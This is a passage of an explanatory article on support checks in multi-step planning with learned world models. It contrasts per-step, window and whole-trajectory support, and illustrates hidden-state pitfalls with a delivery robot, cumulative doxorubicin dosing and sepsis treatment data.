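# Per-step support and whole-trajectory support in multi-step plans

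## Plans, learned models and the data behind them

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting where they would lead. It makes these predictions with a model of its surroundings, and in robotics, engineers often fit that model to recordings of a machine at work. Such a model can be trusted mainly in situations that resemble the recorded ones. Many planners therefore check that each step of a plan stays close to the data, or within its "support", as statisticians call it. Much of the research on these checks comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn how to act from a fixed set of recordings, without trying actions out.

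### States, actions and trajectories

In a hypothetical example, operators steer a wheeled delivery robot around an office building by remote control on 200 drives of five minutes each. Twice a second, a logger stores the robot's position, heading and speed, along with the command it received, which gives 600 steps per drive and 120,000 in all. Real projects can be about this size. *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model* (2026) uses 500 trajectories from a single indoor environment, but it first trains the model on a large public dataset because training on the new scene alone gave worse predictions.

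The robot's *state*, $s$, is its position, heading and speed at one moment. The *action*, $a$, is the command for the next half second, which consists of a forward speed and a turning rate. A *transition* is a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over a whole drive, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$. A *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The human operators followed a policy in this sense, though nobody wrote it down.

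The standard mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds from states, actions, a rule $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability of the next state, and a reward for each step. Leaving the reward aside, the probability of a trajectory is a product:

$$p(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \ldots) = p_0(s_0)\;\times\;\pi(a_0|s_0)\,P(s_1|s_0,a_0)\;\times\;\pi(a_1|s_1)\,P(s_2|s_1,a_1)\;\times\;\cdots$$

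Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Every later factor depends only on the current state and the action just chosen. This is valid only if the state is *complete* (or Markov), meaning that it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. The states in the robot's log may well be incomplete. A robot carrying a heavy parcel takes longer to stop than an empty one, and the log doesn't record the load. Camera images can also be incomplete, since an image of a door could come from many places in a building; Murphy calls this perceptual aliasing. Including the entire history always makes a state complete, but each state is then a long sequence, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice in the data.

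### Fitting a model and searching it for a plan

A *learned model*, or world model, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In the simplest version, engineers choose a function $f$ that minimizes the average squared error $\|f(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\|^2$ over the 120,000 recorded transitions. The same method works with images instead of coordinates. In *Navigation World Models*, Bar, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a network of up to a billion parameters on video from robots and people. It predicts the next camera view, in compressed form, from up to four past views and a navigation command.

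To predict several steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's output back in as input. From the true starting state $s_0$ it computes $\hat s_1 = f(s_0,a_0)$, then $\hat s_2 = f(\hat s_1,a_1)$, and so on. The result is a *rollout*. Only $s_0$ is measured, so an error at one step carries into the next and can grow. A *plan* is an action sequence together with the states the model predicts for it.

Finding a good plan is then a search problem. The crudest method, random shooting, draws many action sequences at random, rolls each one out and keeps the best. Most of the systems described here use a refinement of it, the cross-entropy method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives the procedure for a learned model:

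1. Draw $N$ action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Roll each sequence out and compute its cost, the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal.
3. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Reset the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the $K$ survivors, and go back to the first step.

After a fixed number of rounds, the final mean becomes the plan. The search chooses between action sequences only by ranking their predicted costs, without using their true outcomes. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) uses more than 60 hours of drives from six kinds of robot. It reports that with an earlier model, DINO-WM, the predicted cost was nearly flat around the correct plan, so the sequences kept in each round did not point towards the goal. A predictor can be accurate from one step to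 the next and still lead the search to a poor plan.

Usually a robot executes only the first action of a plan, then measures its new state and plans again, a scheme called model predictive control. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares replanning with planning once on three simulated tasks. With a small search, planning once instead of replanning cut one model's success rate from 89.6% to 61.8% in a maze, from 36.1% to 12.5% at pushing a block, and from 54.9% to 27.1% on a task with a wall. With a wider search, the loss shrank to 13.9 points on the maze and wall tasks and to 0.7 points on block pushing. Replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction because real measurements keep replacing predicted ones. But the robot still chooses each first action by how good the whole predicted rollout looks. Jing and Boularias (2025) point out in *Bounding Distributional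 Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* that replanning does not make the distant predictions any more reliable.

### Why planners stay near the data

Engineers test the robot's model by setting aside some of the 200 drives and comparing its predictions with what happened on them. A low error on those drives is evidence that the model is accurate in situations the operators created. It provides very little evidence about a full-speed turn on the wet floor by the entrance if no operator ever tried one.

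For passive forecasting that gap might not matter much, because unusual inputs would be rare. But a planner generates its own inputs and keeps the ones with the best predicted results. For example, the model might wrongly predict that the robot can pass through a glass partition, because no operator ever drove into it. The route through the partition is shorter than any real route, so the planner ranks it first. If one candidate in a thousand contains an error of this kind, a search over 9,000 candidates will find about nine of them and rank them at the top. Errors that make a plan look worse than it is hardly matter to the search, because it discards those plans. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, describes the same effect in offline reinforcement learning without a planner. An untried action can receive an arbitrarily high estimated value because no data contradict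 it, so the program ends up preferring untested actions.

One remedy is to search only near familiar behaviour. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) draws its candidates from a distribution centred on an existing policy's action, because implausible actions lead to prediction errors that the search can exploit. Jing and Boularias change the cost instead of the candidates. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the states in the data. It reconstructs states unlike the data poorly, so the planner adds the reconstruction error at each predicted state to the cost of the plan. With world models trained on deliberately small datasets, the average distance between the final and the desired arrangement fell from 9.23 to 5.37 for a cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 for a rope, and only from 0.39 to 0.36 for a pile of granules. These are averages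 over five scenes per task, using the best of several penalty weights, and one of the other weights left the granules further from the goal than no penalty did. Staying near the data seems to help, but how much depends on the task and on tuning.

Checking a plan's safety by rolling it out and inspecting the predicted states has a weakness, because the same model supplies both the plan and the evidence that it is safe. The planning cost that Bar and colleagues define can include such a check, as a large penalty for every predicted state outside a designated safe set. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, with training data that contain no entries into one of them. When a rollout takes the car into that region, the next predicted image shows it safely outside,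 which makes a safety check based on these predictions far too optimistic.

Dangerous events are also the most likely to be missing from the training data. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), warns that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training set. Careful operators make this worse because they avoid actions such as driving a delivery robot down the stairs. Some safety methods therefore assume that the model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that keeps estimating the prediction error while the robot operates, and judges actions by the worst outcome compatible with that error. Without such a safeguard, a prediction of no collision is only as reliable as the model, and a support check is meant to give reason to believe the model's predictions will hold.

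### Measuring support with finite data

The textbook definition of the support of a distribution $p$, used in *LASER* (2026), is the set $\{x \mid p(x)>0\}$. For a die, this is the six faces. The definition is nearly useless for the robot, because position and speed vary continuously and we cannot tell from a finite log where the density is exactly zero. If the fitted distribution of commands is bell-shaped, as is usual, every command has positive density in every state, so the definition rules out nothing. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead counts an action as supported in state $s$ if its density under the data-collecting policy exceeds some small threshold $\epsilon$.

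Even then, one has to estimate the density from sparse data. Each step has six numbers: two coordinates, a heading, a speed and two command values. Dividing the range of each into 20 intervals gives $20^6$, or 64 million, cells, and the 120,000 recorded steps can occupy at most 0.2% of them. The problem is far worse with camera images. Murphy gives the example of a picture with 150,528 values, which an encoder might compress to about a thousand. No new state will match a recorded one exactly, so any practical check needs a score for whether the two are close enough.

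Density is the most direct choice. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every recorded point and averages the bumps. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) applies it to state-action pairs and scores each by $\tau - \log p(s,a)$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare kernel density estimation with four kinds of neural density model, scoring each action together with the predicted next state. They found that likelihood scales differ substantially between kinds of model, so each needs its own threshold.

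A distance is simpler to compute. Wanjari takes the mean distance from a state-action pair to the ten nearest recorded pairs. The cut-off is set so that the closest 30% of the data receive no penalty, so the other 70% of the steps count as somewhat unfamiliar even though they really happened. Any distance also depends on a choice of units. For the delivery robot, somebody has to decide how many degrees of heading count as much as a metre of corridor.

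The third common score measures how much several copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, disagree, so it needs no measure of distance. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere. Seo and colleagues set the warning threshold on held-out recordings, so that familiar transitions fall below it with a chosen probability. They score the state and action that go into a prediction and do not rely on the state that comes out, because predictions from unfamiliar inputs tend to look familiar, like the car that reappears in a safe place. Bar and colleagues saw their model's output drift towards its training images in the same way. This is a reason not to score predicted states alone, as the autoencoder of Jing and Boularias does. However, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that, in one widely used type of model,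 disagreement reflects the error of a single step but does not reliably reflect that of a long rollout.

These scores usually take one state, or one state and one action, at a time. Adding them up along a plan still treats each step separately, so the same steps in a different order get the same total.

Suppose the robot's 200 drives fall into two groups. In the mornings it carried parcels from the loading bay along a corridor to the lobby. In the afternoons it drove empty from the lobby down a ramp to the workshop. Someone asks it to take a parcel from the loading bay to the workshop, and the planner joins the two routes. Every position, speed and command in the plan is close to dozens of recorded ones, so each step passes the check. Yet no recorded drive runs from the bay to the workshop, and the robot has never carried a parcel down the ramp. What, if anything, has the check established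 about the plan as a whole?

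## Five kinds of support and the argument from steps to plans

The check on the parcel plan covered one step at a time. A check could also cover the predicted outcome of each step, several steps in a row, or the whole route, and a plan can pass one of these checks but fail another.

### From single states to whole trajectories

Suppose for now that the robot has finitely many states and actions, so that "in the support" can simply mean "has positive probability". Suppose also that the operators could go on recording drives for ever. Support then has five versions, each covering more of a drive than the one before:

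1. A *state* $s$ has support if the robot is sometimes in $s$.
2. A *state-action pair* $(s,a)$ has support if the operators sometimes give command $a$ in $s$. A plan has per-step support when all its pairs do.
3. A *transition* $(s,a,s')$ has support if the robot sometimes moves from $s$ to $s'$ under command $a$.
4. A *window* of $k$ steps, $(s_t,a_t,\ldots,a_{t+k-1},s_{t+k})$, has support if this whole run sometimes occurs within a single drive. A window of one step is a transition, so $k$ is at least 2 here.
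5. A *whole trajectory* has support if the operators sometimes produce exactly this sequence, from the first state to the last.

Support for a larger item implies support for everything inside it. If one drive in a thousand follows a certain trajectory, then each window, transition, pair and state in that trajectory turns up in at least one drive in a thousand. (A plan's last predicted state has no action after it, so a check on pairs omits it and a check on transitions includes it.)

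None of the implications holds in reverse. For example, the robot is often at the top of the ramp, but if the operators always go down slowly, the full-speed command has no support there.

A state-action pair can have support when the predicted transition doesn't. Operators often drive forward along the corridor beside the mail room, and a faulty model might predict that this command takes the robot through the wall. The data includes the places on both sides of the wall and the command, but no recorded drive contains that jump. With a complete state and unlimited data, this mismatch can arise only from a wrong prediction, because every outcome that can follow a recorded pair eventually appears in the data. Checking transitions is therefore partly a test of the model. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which trains a program to schedule jobs on machines, measures support for transitions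 by encoding the states before and after each decision and taking the mean distance to the ten nearest such pairs in the data.

Now suppose half the drives go from A through M to B, and the other half go from C through M to D. The plan A, M, D consists of two recorded transitions, but no drive contains both, so the two-step window has no support. The same problem can occur with longer windows. If both kinds of drive share a stretch of $k$ states instead of the single state M, every window of $k$ steps in the joined plan has support, but the whole plan has none. Suppose the delivery robot's morning and afternoon drives share ten logged states in the lobby, which is about five seconds of driving. The joined route passes a check on windows of ten steps, and only windows of at least eleven steps reveal that no drive connected the two halves.

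### When supported steps are enough

Supported transitions do guarantee a supported trajectory when the state is complete, the plan starts where recorded drives start, and a single Markov policy generated all the data, meaning one that chooses by the current state alone and does not change over time. The probability of a trajectory is then the product given earlier, with a factor $p_0(s_0)$ for the start and factors $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ and $P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ for each step.

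If every transition in a plan has support, then every factor in the product is positive. The first factor is positive because some drives start in $s_0$. The others are positive because each transition $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ occurs in the data, which would be impossible if either $\pi(a_t|s_t)$ or $P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ were zero. Since there are finitely many factors, their product is also positive.

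Under these conditions, a combination missing from the log is merely rare and would appear if recording went on long enough. The proof does not establish how long that would take. It also depends on the strict definition of support. If engineers instead accept any step with a probability above 0.1, a plan of twenty steps with a probability of 0.5 each passes at every step, even though the probability of the whole plan is below one in a million.

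### Data from several policies

Most datasets have more than one author. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, describe such data with a context $h$, which might be a particular user, a goal or a spoken instruction. For each trajectory, nature draws a context once, and the matching policy $\beta_h$ then chooses all the actions. The log does not record $h$. The probability of a trajectory becomes

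$$p(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_T)=\prod_{t}P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\;\times\;\sum_h p(h)\,p_0(s_0|h)\prod_{t}\beta_h(a_t|s_t)$$

The right-hand part is now a sum of products. Each step of a plan may be possible under some policy even though no single policy makes every step possible. Every term of the sum is then zero.

Ghugare and colleagues give an example with five states and two actions, up and right. One policy starts in state 2 and goes up through state 3 to state 5. The other starts in state 1 and goes right through state 3 to state 4. Each policy collects half of the trajectories. Even with infinite data, no trajectory contains both state 2 and state 4, so the plan 2, 3, 4 has probability zero, although each of its two transitions occurs in half of all trajectories.

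The zero comes from the part of the formula that describes the people or programs that collected the data, because the policy that starts in state 2 never turns right. The left-hand part, the dynamics, equals 1 for this plan, because going right from state 3 leads to state 4 wherever the trajectory began. A model that has learned the two transitions will predict the new route correctly. So a trajectory can lack support for reasons unrelated to whether the plan would work.

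The same paper compares the data with what a *cloned* policy would produce. Cloning means imitating how often each action follows each state, without regard to who chose it:

$$\beta(a|s)=\sum_h \beta_h(a|s)\,p(h|s)$$

Here $p(h|s)$ is the probability that context $h$ was in force, given that the trajectory reached $s$. In state 3 the two contexts are equally likely, so the cloned policy goes up half the time and right half the time. A quarter of its trajectories run 2, 3, 4. Lemma 4.1 of the paper shows that, for some collections of policies, the cloned policy visits each state as often as the data does, but a state and a later state occur together with a different frequency. Ghugare and colleagues attribute this to the context, which stays fixed for the whole trajectory in the data, while the cloned policy in effect redraws it at every step. They also prove that an extra context switch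 never removes a state from the set that can be reached later. In their experiments, methods that only imitate recorded trajectories mostly failed to find such joined routes.

In the five-state example, both policies pass through exactly the same state, which makes it tidier than most real data. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that this rarely happens outside small discrete problems. An ant walking on a sheet of paper crosses its own path far more often than a fly does in a room. They distinguish *exact stitching*, where two recorded trajectories share a waypoint, from *generalized stitching*, where they do not. A delivery robot with continuous positions and speeds will nearly always need generalized stitching, so its plan has to bridge a small gap that no recorded drive covers. Whether the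 step across that gap has support depends on how close the recorded data must be to count.

Combining familiar tasks doesn't guarantee familiar states either. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a task *closed* if all its solutions can stay among the states in the training data, and *open* if solutions are likely to leave them. In one of their open tasks, an agent that has practised moving boxes from one quarter of a board to a neighbouring quarter must move them to the quarter diagonally opposite. It could do this in two practised moves, but it may carry one box all the way to the goal while others are still in the quarter between. That arrangement never arose in training, so the plan already fails the check on single states, even though it sounds like two familiar tasks done in sequence.

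### Equal visit counts, different trajectories

The cloned policy matches the data in how often it visits each state, and this is an instance of a general theorem. The *occupancy* of a policy is the weighted number of times it visits each pair,

$$\nu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. According to the theorem, as stated in the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, for any policy and starting distribution there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy. This holds even for a policy that remembers everything it has done, and so it also holds for a mixture of operators. The Markov policy is easy to write down: in each state, take each action with the share it has in the occupancy, $\pi'(a|s)=\nu(s,a)/\nu(s)$, where $\nu(s)$ is the sum of $\nu(s,a)$ over all actions.

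The proof is short. However much a policy remembers, the next state depends only on the current pair, so its occupancy satisfies

$$\nu(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

Replacing $\nu(s,a)$ with $\nu(s)\,\pi'(a|s)$ gives linear equations for the state visits, which have exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$. The occupancy of $\pi'$ satisfies the same equations, so it must equal $\nu$. The policy $\pi'$ depends on the starting distribution, and from other starting points it may behave quite differently from the original.

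A related result is more convenient for plans of limited length. Some Markov policy, whose action probabilities can vary with time, gives every state-action pair the same probability at each time step as the original policy does. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) quotes this result from a textbook by Puterman. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) extends the equivalence to continuous states, the case that matters for robots, and finds that it can fail when the occupancy is infinite.

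The theorem is useful because the expected total reward of a policy is the sum of $\nu(s,a)$ times the reward for each pair. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same expected total reward, and much of the theory of offline reinforcement learning compares policies by their occupancies, using coverage ratios. But occupancy leaves out the order of events. It gives the share of time the robot spends in the corridor and on the ramp, but not whether any drive included both.

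Policies with the same occupancy can produce very different trajectories, even when there is only one state. Suppose a policy always continues nine times and then stops, so all its trajectories last ten steps. It needs memory to count the steps. The Markov policy with the same occupancy cannot count, so it has to stop with probability one tenth at every step. Without discounting, both policies continue nine times and stop once per trajectory on average. Yet only about 4% of the Markov policy's trajectories last exactly ten steps, while 10% end at the first step and 35% last longer than ten.

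Still, replacing the original policy with the Markov policy $\pi'$ can add trajectories but never removes any. Every state-action pair in a trajectory the original policy can produce has positive occupancy, so the formula for $\pi'$ gives each of the trajectory's actions a positive probability. Together with the product argument, this means that when the state is complete, a plan with a supported start passes a check on transitions if and only if the Markov policy with the data's occupancy could have produced it. In the five-state example, that policy is the cloned one, and it does produce the route 2, 3, 4.

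### Why most real trajectories are new

So far we have assumed unlimited data. With a finite log, nearly every long trajectory is missing from the data, even in the simplest case of one Markov policy. Suppose a robot chooses between two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, its movements are deterministic, and it always starts in the same place. A log of 10,000 episodes contains about 5,000 examples of each action at each step, which is plenty for fitting a model. But there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible action sequences, so the log would cover less than 1% of them even if every episode were different.

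Windows fall between single steps and whole trajectories. At a given point in the episode, there are 1,024 possible runs of ten actions, so each has about ten examples. There are 16,384 possible runs of fourteen actions, which is more than the number of episodes. The longest window engineers can usefully check depends at least as much on the amount of data as on what they want to rule out.

Suppose the same robot records more episodes for testing under the same policy. More than 99% of them will follow a sequence that is absent from the first 10,000. These episodes are physically possible and come from the same distribution as the training data, yet a check that rejected every new sequence would reject nearly all of them. It would reject all of the delivery robot's drives, which have 600 steps each and continuous states. A new sequence is therefore not in itself a defect in a plan, because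 ordinary behaviour also produces new sequences.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* relies on the same arithmetic. A policy that picks uniformly among the feasible actions reproduces a particular schedule with probability

$$\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A(s_t)|}$$

where $|\mathcal A(s_t)|$ is the number of feasible actions at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps. This falls exponentially with $H$, while each single decision stays common. The program learned only from random schedules, so it had little chance of ever seeing an excellent one whole. On a standard set of scheduling problems it nevertheless reached an average gap of 15.2% from the reference solutions, against 18.2% for DANIEL, a program that learned by trial and error. Scheduling is a favourable setting, though. Each decision's reward is the exact change in the length of the schedule, and every trajectory is complete.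 When either of these conditions failed, the advantage of random data shrank or reversed.

### Three premises

If novelty is harmless in these cases, there should be an argument explaining why, and it should also show what would make novelty harmful. The argument that a planner with a per-step check implicitly relies on goes like this:

- **P1.** The state is complete: given the current state and action, the past makes no difference to what happens next.
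- **P2.** The model is accurate at every supported pair the plan uses.
- **P3.** Errors do not grow enough to separate the real states from the predicted ones.
- **Conclusion.** The prediction is sound, however new the combination of steps.

The argument proceeds one step at a time. The robot measures its state at the start, so prediction and reality agree. Suppose they are still close after $t$ steps. By P2, the model accurately predicts the next step from the predicted state. The real robot is in a slightly different state, but by P3 the difference does not become large over the next step. By P1, it doesn't matter that the robot has never reached this state by this route before. So prediction and reality are still close after $t+1$ steps, and the same reasoning applies until the plan ends. The argument never uses the probability of the whole trajectory. Someone who thinks an unprecedented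 sequence is dangerous in itself has to say which premise it violates.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a result that amounts to the ideal case. They define extrapolation error as the difference between a policy's value in the real environment and its value computed from a fixed dataset. In a finite, deterministic environment, a policy that keeps to the recorded state-action pairs has no extrapolation error. The state is complete by assumption, one recording of a pair shows its only possible outcome, and there is no initial error to grow.

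P2 can be false when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a door opens for the robot nine times out of ten, and the log contains one attempt. The estimate from the data is then that the door either always opens or never does. Either way, the pair has support but P2 is false. Fujimoto and colleagues derive a formula for extrapolation error that adds the error at each step to the errors at the states that follow, so a mistake about the door also affects the estimated value of everything before it.

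A method called MOReL allows for imperfect models. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is *known* only if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to lie within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the planner's model, every unknown pair leads to a halt with a heavy penalty. If the starting distribution is known exactly, this model can overstate the true value of a policy by at most

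$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. The error $\alpha$ is what P2 limits. The factor in front of it shows why P3 is needed as well, because it grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, that number is 100 and the factor is 19,800. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 allows an overestimate of about 20, when the best possible total is 100. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 allows 198, almost the entire range from −100 to 100, and the guarantee becomes nearly worthless. This is a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel, but it shows that "accurate at each step" has to be a much stricter standard for a long plan than for a short one.

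Kidambi and colleagues define known pairs by the model's accuracy, which they say nearby data and a good representation of the state, such as one based on physics, can help establish. The checks on density, distance and disagreement instead measure how familiar a pair looks and treat this as evidence of accuracy. That evidence supports only P2, and engineers also have practical reasons to doubt P3. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, errors that began small accumulated over the rollout.

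For the parcel on the ramp, P1 is the problem because the log doesn't record the load. The model may predict the empty robot's trips with only small errors all the way to the workshop and still be wrong about a loaded robot's stopping distance.

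## Hidden state: when the same observation has different pasts

The parcel plan goes wrong in the lobby because the log omits the load, so a loaded morning arrival and an empty afternoon departure can produce the same entry there. A planner that joins them at that entry in effect unloads the parcel without the plan showing it.

If the log omits speed and heading, a plan can join a drive that passes north through a doorway at full speed to one that sets off south from a standstill in the same doorway. The robot would then have to reverse direction within half a second, which is impossible. If the log omits brake wear, a plan can combine the sharp stops of a new robot with the long service of an old one. People's intentions are even harder to log. Operators might drive past someone at a crossing only after that person waves them through. The log records the person's position but not the wave,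 so driving on always looks safe. A plan that drives on whenever someone is waiting then has support at every step, but it will eventually hit someone.

A model fitted to such a log learns an average over the pasts in the data. Let $o$ be the recorded observation and $u$ whatever it omits. With unlimited data, the best the model can learn is

$$P_{\text{data}}(o'|o,a)=\sum_u P(o'|o,a,u)\;p_{\text{data}}(u|o,a)$$

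The weights $p_{\text{data}}(u|o,a)$ are the shares of each hidden condition $u$ among the recorded cases with observation $o$ and action $a$. A plan that reaches $o$ by another route can have different weights, and then the prediction is wrong even though the model fits the data perfectly. Every robot recorded on the ramp was empty, so "empty" has weight 1 there. Testing the model on held-out drives won't expose the problem, because those robots were empty on the ramp too, so P2 can still appear to hold when P1 fails.

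### A routine dose and a dangerous total

The chemotherapy drug doxorubicin, for example, damages the heart muscle a little with each dose, and the damage adds up. Pfizer's prescribing information, *DOXORUBICIN*, recommends 60 to 75 milligrams per square metre of body surface every 21 days when doctors use the drug alone. It puts the risk of heart-muscle disease at 1 to 2% for a total dose of 300 mg/m² and 6 to 20% for 500 mg/m², and warns of increased risk above 550 mg/m².

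*Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin* (Swain, Whaley and Ewer, 2003) pooled 630 patients from three trials. The patients received 3,570 doses of 50 mg/m² in total, and 32 patients developed heart failure that a cardiologist attributed to the drug, an average of 0.9% per dose. The last column below shows what the risk would be if every dose carried this average risk.

| Total dose (mg/m²) | Doses of 50 | Patients still at risk | Estimated heart failure | Heart failure at 0.9% per dose |
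|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 388 | 2% | 5% |
| 400 | 8 | 131 | 5% | 7% |
| 500 | 10 | 71 | 16% | 9% |
| 550 | 11 | 41 | 26% | 9% |
| 700 | 14 | 7 | 48% | 12% |

A planner might have records of the tumour's size, the latest heart scan and the dose at each visit, but no running total of the doses. A dose of 50 mg/m² for a patient with a normal scan is among the most common entries, so a plan of fourteen such doses passes at every step. If the model has learned the average risk, it predicts a 12% risk of heart failure, whereas Swain and colleagues estimate 48%. Checking windows of four doses would not help, because the last four doses of a long course look like the first four.

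The heart scan is a poor substitute for the total. The scans in these trials measured the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Earlier researchers had treated a decline of 30 percentage points as a warning sign, but 21 of the 32 patients with heart failure had a smaller decline, and many patients who stayed well had similar declines.

### Sequential positivity

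Statisticians who estimate the effects of long treatments have a condition that rules out this mistake. They call it *sequential positivity*. *HiSTOR* (2026), which works in a framework going back to Robins (1986), states it as

$$\Pr(X_t=x_t \mid \mathcal H_t=h_t)>0$$

Here $x_t$ is the treatment the plan prescribes at time $t$, and $h_t$ is the patient's whole record up to then, including earlier treatments. The condition must hold for every history that can arise under the plan. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* makes explicit that treatments the plan would never give do not matter. For the fourteenth dose of doxorubicin, the condition requires that doctors sometimes give 50 mg/m² to such a patient after thirteen earlier doses, however often they give it to other patients with such a scan.

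Conditioning on the history closes the gap between steps and trajectories. By the chain rule of probability, any recorded sequence of observations and actions has probability

$$p(o_0)\prod_t \Pr(a_t|h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}|h_t,a_t)$$

If every action and every predicted observation has positive probability given the history before it, the whole sequence has positive probability too. This doesn't require assuming a complete state or a single policy. It holds for a mixture of operators because the history contains whatever their earlier actions reveal about who is driving.

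The wave at the crossing influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome but was not logged. Positivity does not exclude such hidden influences, so causal inference also needs *sequential ignorability*, the assumption that no such influences exist. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) give a medical example in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so a log that omits the severity of illness makes treatment look harmful. They add that no statistic computed from the data can confirm that the log includes every such factor.

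Positivity can fail in two ways, which *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) calls structural and practical. In a structural failure, a given treatment never follows a given history, so more data will not help. For example, Pfizer instructs doctors to stop doxorubicin in patients with signs of heart-muscle disease, so a hospital that follows this instruction will never record what another dose does to such a patient. In a practical failure, the treatment can follow the history, but the dataset has few or no examples.

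Whole-trajectory support can be very poor in practice, even for ordinary treatment. Gottesman and colleagues used records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The researchers trained a policy on most of the records, then searched a test set of 3,855 patients for those whose doctors had made the policy's choice at every step. On average, 25 patients matched, and their stays lasted 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients, with an average stay of 6 intervals, because very few patients with long stays receive the usual treatment at every step.

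The few patients whose treatment matches a policy may also differ from everyone else. A policy of never treating anyone seemed to outperform all the others under one of the estimators Gottesman and colleagues tried. The only patients who matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for these treatments, and they were already at lower risk.

Dividing the same hospital stays into shorter steps further reduces the usable data for evaluating a new policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, did this with 18,377 stays. They weight each test patient by how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to choose that patient's treatments. They then compute the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of patients the estimate relies on. For one family of policies, it was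 306 with eight-hour steps, 162 with four-hour steps, 81 with two-hour steps and 48 with one-hour steps. Part of this decline occurred because Sun and Tang set a lower minimum effective sample size for shorter steps when choosing policies, and a second family showed a less regular pattern. But the main reason they give, which applies generally, is that more decision points give a policy more opportunities to depart from what the doctors did.

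*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports an extreme violation of positivity for patients who would have to sustain a treatment for ten years. The violation was still large at five years but eased at three years and one year, once the analysis kept only patients with a reasonable chance of each treatment. Analysts can fill the gaps with a model of outcomes, but *Adaptive Sparsening and Smoothing of the Treatment Model for Longitudinal Causal Inference* notes that this leads to bias unless the model is correct where it extrapolates, and the same applies to a planner that uses a learned model.

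### Stitching histories instead of states

Reinforcement learning on fixed data pays for histories in another way. Its programs often improve on their data by stitching recorded trajectories together. Suppose trajectory A passes through state $m$ and fails, while trajectory B passes through $m$ and succeeds. The program estimates the value $Q$ of an action from its reward $r$ and the value $V$ of the states it leads to,

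$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

B's success raises $V(m)$, which through the formula also raises the values of the steps in A's first half. The program can then follow A to $m$ and B from there.

*Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) examines what happens when the state is incomplete and the program uses the whole history $\tau$ in its place. The formula then needs $V(\tau_t)$, the value of A's history at the meeting point. B arrived with a different history, so its success counts only towards the value of B's history, and the program never learns that A's first half was worth taking. This separation is correct when one robot is loaded and the other is empty, but it also separates two empty robots if one of them swerved slightly four minutes earlier.

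They work out the cost for an algorithm that lowers its value estimates wherever data are scarce. With $N$ recorded steps and episodes of $H$ steps, its expected shortfall from the best policy is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

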